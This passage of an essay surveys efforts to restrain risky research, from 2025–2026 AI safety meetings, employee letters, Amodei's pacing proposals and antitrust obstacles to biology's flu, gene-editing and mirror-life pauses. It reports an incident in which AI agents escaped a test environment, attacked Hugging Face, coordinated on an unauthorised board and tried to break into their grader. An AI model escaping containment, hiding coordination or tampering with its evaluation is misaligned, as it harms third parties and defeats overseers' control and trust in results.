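The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) set out what scientists should study. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from the leading American companies and from Chinese universities, met in Singapore in April 2025 with the government's support. They grouped the research into assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and correcting systems in use.

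The new list looks much like the agenda that came out of San Juan ten years earlier. The main advance was that Singapore's government supported it and Chinese and American scientists wrote it together. The participants also looked for research that competitors could safely share because it would benefit them all. They largely avoided policy, which probably made agreement possible.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of world leaders on AI. About 700 people attended. As its name suggests, the association wanted to bring together people worried about losing control of AI and people worried about discrimination, surveillance and other present harms. The two groups had often argued over which problem deserved attention. The association is also a standing organisation with members, which Michie lacked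 in the 1970s, so its work can continue if one organiser loses interest or money.

The Curve, a yearly conference in Berkeley run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, does not try to produce a joint text. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) described the few hundred researchers, company executives, activists, politicians and journalists who attended in October 2026. Much of the conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

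Pariser found the gathering friendly, but with "fear and dread bordering on panic" just underneath. A friend at a major laboratory had listened to a rival's plan for keeping its AI under control and found it basically the same as their own. The friend said that every company had a plan for the next 14 months, but nobody had a reasonable one for after that.

Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help, the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion. One panel described how it might arrive without anyone deciding to allow it. AI agents would write most of the code in early 2027, run most of the experiments by the middle of the year and set the research agenda by the end. People would still review the work but would gradually stop rejecting any of it. A regulator would have no obvious place to set a limit, because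 no step looks very different from the one before. One panellist proposed letting a company use a new model for its own research only after the model had been public for some months.

In a separate debate, one speaker wanted Congress to pass urgent legislation to control the pace of AI development. The opponent preferred to make companies liable for harm and require them to insure each other, though nobody knows how to price insurance against human extinction. Pariser thought insurance alone would be too slow, because social media companies had operated for more than 15 years before they faced much legal risk.

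### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026, a meeting was deliberately held in New Orleans without the AI industry. It led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published that March, which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

Many of the organisations that endorsed the declaration come from outside the AI field. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American federation of trade unions), the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2015 had put DeepMind's three founders on the organising committee for its first conference, also endorsed it.

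Leaving companies out removes an obvious conflict of interest. The 90% threshold at Asilomar in 2017 probably let executives block proposals they disliked. Participants in New Orleans didn't have to weaken their demands to keep companies involved, but they also couldn't carry out those demands themselves. The declaration's supporters have to persuade legislators and employers instead, and teachers' unions and churches have far more experience of that than AI researchers do.

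### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees of AI companies know things that outside scientists don't, but their contracts may prevent them from talking. In May 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to:

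- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

The letter asked for conditions in which insiders could tell the public that slowing down was necessary, though it did not call for a slowdown itself. A 2025 California law met part of this request by protecting some employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks.

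In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of the rival companies Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

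The largest employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 AI agents escaped from their test environment and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them. OpenAI paused part of its training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

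The letter asked the US government to back international work on methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories were employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

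The employees' open letter made a modest request for tools that Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI endorsed the effort but placed the need for it "at some point in the future", as the blogger Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Even so, people building the systems had admitted that competition discouraged any one company from slowing down alone. The letter was open only to employees of companies that built large models, whereas critics of the pause letter could say that most of its signatories did not build them.

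### Amodei's September plan

Amodei went further on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Since roughly that summer, AI had been improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. And the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, with greater abilities, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
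2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law required it.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The plan depended on the evaluators, because a company has little reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rivals are holding back too. The 2017 principles included nothing like this.

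Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk, whose AI company now operates as SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the general direction, but none of them accepted a specific limit.

Governments reacted less warmly. Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which compared the plan to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The criticism was fair, because Amodei wanted a slowdown that preserved America's lead and kept advanced chips out of China, which gives China little reason to join. The scientists at the International Dialogues had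 at least written their red lines with Chinese colleagues.

David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, replied sharply in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces at length. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, because their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He suspected that they wanted rules in order to hold back smaller competitors. He also argued that they had ordinary business reasons for caution, since customers dislike unpredictable products and a serious cyberattack could cost a company a fortune in damages.

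Sacks was right that any company can slow down by itself, but he assumed that only two were close to the frontier. Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four new models that autumn. If Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped, Google could soon have led the field. Sacks also told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but American law makes that kind of agreement risky.

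### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's analysis shows how a court might apply it to a slowdown.

1. The court would first ask whether there was an agreement. Companies that slow down separately, each for its own reasons, have not made one. They don't need a signed contract to be liable, however, because a court can infer an agreement from what they say and do.
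2. It would then ask whether the parties compete. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI all sell AI models to the same customers.
3. Next comes the effect of the agreement. A promise to improve models more slowly could count as a restriction on output, because customers would get a worse product than competition would have given them.
4. If restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, the court would treat it as illegal "per se", and the companies could not defend it by pointing to its good effects. If the restriction was part of a legitimate joint project, the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

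A safety justification may not save an agreement between companies, even at the last step of an antitrust analysis. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that a profession could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they agreed to slow down because competing to develop AI faster is dangerous.

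Suppose two companies each plan to release a model in March. One discovers that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, and warns the other. If each company then independently decides to wait until June, they are probably within the law. If they agree on a call to wait, a subscriber could argue that they conspired to withhold a better product for three months. The delay and the safety benefit are the same in both cases, but without an agreement neither company knows whether the other will wait.

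Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing such a case may discourage companies from cooperating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter cooperation even when it was demonstrably beneficial.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies used their public statements on 12 September to agree to slow down, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination began earlier, citing the July letter's reference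 to "intense competitive pressure". They do not object to a company slowing down alone, but say these companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual accountability with collective restraint.

The first step looks like the weakest part of their case. An essay and some approving posts, one just three words long, do not obviously amount to an agreement, and nobody had named a limit or a date. The July letter is also poor evidence, because it asked the government to act, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together. But the suit shows what might happen if the companies agreed on something definite.

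Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Amodei and Lehane may both have been right, because they were talking about different things. As Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, the government said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, but this does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

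Officials were wary of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law with the Department of Justice, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concrete concern.

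In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down for safety needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints their answers without names. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described.

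The experts gave different reasons. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon offer other excuses. A third thought the developers had already shown they could not be relied on to protect the public, and preferred regulation in advance. The Chamber did not say how many experts replied, so "most" could mean only a few people. Their advice would also not resolve the hard case, because a letter from the department would not stop a private lawsuit.

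### The White House accord and the record of earlier promises

On 29 September Trump, who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, presented a voluntary accord on what he now wanted officials to call "super intelligence". Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the four layers of control it asks for:

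- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems by accident;
- a team inside the company to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from both.

Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. It is one page long and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

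In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how well companies kept these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using a detailed scoring scheme that gave credit only for publicly disclosed conduct.

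The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Their average there was 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

These scores depend as much on what a company discloses as on what it does. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. The study therefore shows that outsiders could not tell, two years after the promises, whether the 11 companies had kept this one. It does not prove that they broke it. Because nobody could check the promise, it gave competitors little reassurance.

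Embedded evaluators were supposed to solve this problem, but Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality". Companies let evaluators in but restricted what they could see, partly because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

### Should a worried researcher leave?

Some employees had stopped relying on their companies' promises. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) agreed that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Benton was moving to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems and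 that Amodei had cited as an example of an embedded evaluator.

Bengio turned this into general advice on 8 October in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution. He called this motivated reasoning.

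Money makes such reasoning easier, and many Anthropic employees became rich when the company went public in November. In a CBS News interview that month, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio said that researchers who cared about humanity and democracy should "reconsider what they're doing now".

The case for staying is based on the idea that AI's danger depends on how people build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry through what he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can copy its safety methods once it publishes them, and will want to match its practices if those help it recruit. When people choose to join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few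 people have told them.

A safety researcher can reason similarly about a single job. If the researcher leaves, the company will still build the model, perhaps with someone less careful in charge of testing it. Other people did continue Joseph Redmon's work after he gave up computer vision.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, Amodei himself admits that a company raises other companies' standards more when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. The evidence that it raises standards is largely his own account of recruitment, whereas the competition is plain to see. Second, "someone worse would do it" could justify staying at almost any company, however dangerous its work became, so a researcher who relies on it needs to say at what point they would leave. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Zvi objects that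 he doesn't explain how he would find out in time.

Bengio's advice has a corresponding weakness. A few resignations may only remove the most cautious people from the companies. Hundreds at once could slow the work, because experienced researchers are hard to replace, but each person has to decide without knowing how many others will leave. Benton avoided part of this dilemma by moving to METR, since an evaluator can still examine a company's work without depending on it for a salary.

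### A speed limit written into law

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to act. A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other.

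He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, and government power to block unsafe models. To slow recursive self-improvement, he also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, with an exception for safety work.

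Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. A required wait before each model can work on its successor limits the number of generations per year, however fast the models become. A 14-day wait allows about 26 generations, a 60-day wait about six and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's rule therefore changes little while new models are months apart, but it would matter if AI could build a successor in days. Someone would still have to decide which models count as new and powerful, and a company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted.

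Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This is one of the few cases in which a leading developer has publicly postponed work for safety, and the meetings of 2009 and 2017 did not produce this kind of change. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over competitors.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for rules or limits at about the same time. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies share limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and that each company prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis backed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, saw "no path forward without regulation".

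Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies could afford the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models could not. Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier models, so a firm that adapts a small one might never have to comply, although a badly written law could still cover it. Bengio rejected a similar accusation in September, arguing that a voluntary slowdown would cost the large companies enormous sums, according to *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив* in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. His argument works better for a slowdown than for regulation, because rules that cost every company money can still favour the richest ones.

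Others thought Amodei had asked for too little, and Casar repeated his call for a ban. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi pointed out that a pause that included China would address only the first reason, and wanted Amodei to say whether he would support one. If he would, the main obstacle is diplomatic, but if not, he and Bengio disagree about whether anyone yet knows how to build such systems safely, which a treaty would not settle.

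On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay and found no new laws and no real enforcement.

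## Biologists' later meetings, from flu research to mirror life

Biologists have more practice than AI companies at restraining their own research. Since the 1975 Asilomar conference, they have tried to do so with bird flu, human gene editing, protein design and mirror life, although AI researchers usually cite only Asilomar. By the time of these later attempts, biology had become a much larger and more commercial field, and the results were mixed.

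### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. A US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out details that someone might misuse, and an international argument followed.

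On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. The board's chair had helped promote the idea, and the researchers modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Fouchier said it was "a pity that it has come to this" and admitted that they were worried the government might step in.

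The resemblance to the 1974 moratorium was limited. Berg's group had asked for a halt before anyone had done the experiments it feared, whereas the flu researchers had already finished the experiments that caused alarm. They also wrote in their letter that they needed to "clearly explain the benefits" of the research, which suggests they saw the problem largely as one of public understanding.

Nobody could legally enforce the pause, but NIH had paid for both studies and promised that US agencies would observe the pause too. A laboratory that broke it would have risked its grants. In February a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending the 60-day pause until the authorities had settled the safety conditions, and the researchers agreed. The advisory board meanwhile reversed its advice, with a vote of 12 to 6 on one of the papers, and the journals published both in full.

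That October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had decided. Those that had decided disagreed on containment. Canada wanted the highest level for such viruses, while Dutch advisers were satisfied with the lower level that Fouchier's laboratory already used. In January 2013 the original signatories and one new one declared the pause over. One reason Fouchier and García-Sastre gave, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, was that a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway.

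The pause lasted about six times as long as the researchers had first promised, and nobody seems to have broken it. But the researchers themselves decided when to end it, and they did not replace it with a common rule.

### The US government stops the money

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, issued its own rules for funding such research in February 2013. The most important condition, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, was that the virus could also arise in nature. Studying a virus that could not would do little to prepare anyone for a pandemic, and the virus would probably threaten people only if it escaped from the project.

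These rules covered a single strain. HHS had to extend them that August, after another strain, H7N9, had killed people in China.

In 2014 the government's laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a milder flu sample with H5N1. None of the accidents involved engineered viruses, but they undermined the claim that leading laboratories could be trusted to avoid mistakes. One group of scientists called for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential.

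The field was so divided that a second voluntary pause would have been hard to arrange, but the White House could act without researchers' agreement. In October 2014 it stopped federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, with an exception for urgent work. HHS lifted the halt for its own grants in December 2017, when it began to review risky proposals individually.

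HHS considered only four proposals under this review in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein points out that some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If they understood it correctly, most of this research went unreviewed.

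Vague definitions also caused political trouble. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, where COVID-19 was first detected, and Anthony Fauci of NIH denied it. Epstein traces the shouting match partly to their different definitions of the term. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that the government's rules required HHS to review.

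In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) announced that it would no longer fund any "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work in their own projects can lose federal funding for up to five years. The American microbiologists' society objected that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, replied that the society had brought the ban on itself by defending its members' privileges. This view is partisan, and anger over COVID-19 probably mattered more than anything the society did.

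Even this ban applies only to federally funded research. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work as well would take a new law.

### Gene editing and the Chinese babies

The gene-editing technique CRISPR, developed in 2012, made it much easier to change a chosen piece of DNA. A child born from an edited embryo may pass the change on to later generations. Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the technique's inventors, feared that somebody would create such a child before society had discussed it. In January 2015 she brought together a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists for a day in Napa, California. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of the organisers of the 1975 conference, took part. In *Science* that spring, the group strongly discouraged any attempt to make edited babies for the time being.

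Shortly afterwards a Chinese team published experiments on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The subject needed a more international discussion than a day's meeting in California, so in December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington, with Baltimore as chair. The organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with pregnancies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has two very similar conditions.

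The summit let laboratory research on embryos continue. It did not call for a moratorium, choose anyone to judge whether society had reached a consensus, or create a way to find out who was planning a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2017 a committee of the American academies added that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions, which a scientist looking for permission could read as encouragement.

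In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had reliable ways to prevent a father from infecting his child. Several American scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy, and some had advised him against editing the embryos, but none had told the public. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community.

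In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally and found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents. The verdict rested on Chinese law, not on the summit's statement, which had no legal force. China's guidelines had ruled out edited pregnancies since 2003, but they carried no clear criminal penalty. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

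The case closely matches the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories and fertility clinics had the necessary skills and nearly all of them held back, but one team did not, and the babies were born. The summits still gave other scientists and governments a standard for condemning the experiment at once. The historian Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that a further summit in 2023 also opposed the practice, which is illegal in most countries.

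In 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a fixed-term global moratorium, a step the summit had avoided. They wanted governments to declare it, because a statement by scientists had not been enough. Commercial interest has since grown, and in 2025 an American start-up raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

### Protein designers promise to buy carefully

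Protein designers chose much more limited restraints. They use AI software to design proteins not found in nature, which may lead to new medicines and vaccines but might also help someone design a toxin. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, led by David Baker, held a meeting on these risks in October 2023. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists published a set of commitments, and the number of signatories later passed 170.

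They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The second promise is useful because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. Laboratories usually order the DNA that encodes a new protein from a specialist company, which can check both the order and the customer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point between digital design and physical reality.

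If one supplier charges less because it does no screening, a signatory has to buy from a more expensive one that does. If enough laboratories do the same, the cheaper company has a reason to start screening too. The promise is also easy to understand, and an auditor could check it from a laboratory's invoices.

But nobody audits the invoices, and signatories face no penalty for breaking the promise. Many probably gave up little, since the largest suppliers had been screening voluntarily for years. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would not sign, and could look for a supplier that didn't screen orders. The commitment protects people only if it helps to make screening universal.

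Governments could do that more directly. In 2024 the Biden administration set out a rule that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

Screening may also miss AI-designed sequences. Chan and colleagues warn that it has relied largely on similarity to known hazards, which these sequences may not resemble. In 2025 a team that included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published evidence of this weakness. The researchers had kept the evidence confidential while suppliers improved their software, and they restricted access to the most sensitive data. This restraint was more demanding than the 2024 promise, because scientists normally gain by publishing quickly and in full.

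The field is also much larger than the group that signed the commitments. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI tools for biology across 76 countries. The analysis covered 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so a designer's signature does not bind everyone who downloads them.

### Scientists warn against their own goal

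Mirror life does not exist yet. Many molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Scientists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs, and a few laboratories hoped to eventually build a whole mirror cell.

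In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some whose long-term goal had been to create mirror bacteria, called for that work to stop. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they warned that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Most had begun as sceptics. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning so that other researchers could check their reasoning.

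Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones designed not to survive outside a laboratory, unless compelling new evidence showed that they were safe. This was stricter than the 1975 approach of matching containment to risk. They argued that safeguards can fail, that someone else could remove them, and that a single escape might be irreversible. They asked funders not to support the work and proposed controls on a few of the components it would need, but they wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

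The warning led to further meetings, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and others in Manchester and Singapore. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting of 125 people, many of them biosafety staff or federal officials, who disagreed about whether to pursue the research. Some saw mirror life as a promising platform for medicine, while others thought nobody should create it. British government science advisers have noted that a mirror bacterium's unusual structure might also make it worse at infecting people, but researchers can't safely build one to find out.

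The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can no longer pay for it. That month, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a wider strategy. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports that RAND wants the United States to work with other scientific powers, above all China, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was supposed to prevent. No treaty forbids mirror life by name. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an October 2026 article in The Straits Times, also called for global rules and for screening of DNA orders.

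### Back to Asilomar in 2025

About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference. The organisers, led by the historian Luis Campos of Rice University and the bioengineer Drew Endy of Stanford, wanted to answer the complaint that a narrow group of scientists had decided everything in 1975. Cobb, who attended, notes that the 1975 meeting had few women and nobody from China or the Global South. This time the guests included social scientists, Indigenous people, artists, and campaigners for and against genetically modified crops. Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, also counts 60 early-career "next-generation leaders".

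The organisers still controlled the guest list. GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, reported that several scientists who shared its doubts had applied but failed to get in. Campaigner Naomi Kosmehl, who attended, wrote in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025) that most participants worked in biotechnology and that those from the Global South had no part in organising the working groups.

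Participants split up to work on five themes: pathogens and weapons, AI, synthetic cells and mirror life, the release of engineered organisms, and the future of biotechnology in society. They soon found that they could not agree on a position even within a single theme. Small groups instead drafted "entreaties", requests for others to consider a problem, and revised them over the next three months. The organisers published every entreaty that at least 10% of participants (about 30 people) endorsed. The threshold for the AI principles at Asilomar 2017 had been 90%.

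Twenty-seven entreaties passed. Because the threshold was low, unusual and detailed proposals survived, but a published text may have had the support of only a small minority. Two entreaties simply set out the arguments for and against reviving extinct animals.

One entreaty condemned biological weapons, a subject the 1975 meeting had left out. Another proposed access levels for AI models used in biology, modelled on the containment levels for laboratories. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives an example of why its drafters wanted shared rules. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, had excluded viruses that infect people from its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added such data and shared the altered model.

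Participants disagreed most deeply about how much had to change. Some wanted specific rules, such as a standard way to assess the risk of releasing an engineered microbe. Many of the younger researchers wanted community laboratories and shared ownership, because they thought the problem was who controlled biotechnology. Others wanted less regulation of any kind. Kosmehl heard one scientist say, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast." When someone suggested refusing money from the Pentagon's research agency, people laughed politely, and one replied that they would have no projects left.

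According to Cobb, participants at the anniversary meeting hardly discussed gain-of-function research, although the organisers had specifically raised it, and did not discuss human gene editing at all. Disputes over these two subjects had tested the 1975 model most severely.

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the new format weakened the result. The biologists of 1975 committed themselves to limits, which NIH could turn into rules. An entreaty asks somebody else to act, so its signatories have promised nothing that a regulator could adopt. This describes the entreaties well but overstates how much depends on a promise. NIH also granted the 1974 letter's request for an advisory committee. Adamala and colleagues mostly made requests as well, and less than two years later the largest public funder of biology refused to pay for mirror organisms. Their requests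 were specific and addressed to people with the power to carry them out, whereas many of the entreaties were addressed to nobody in particular.

### When voluntary restraint holds

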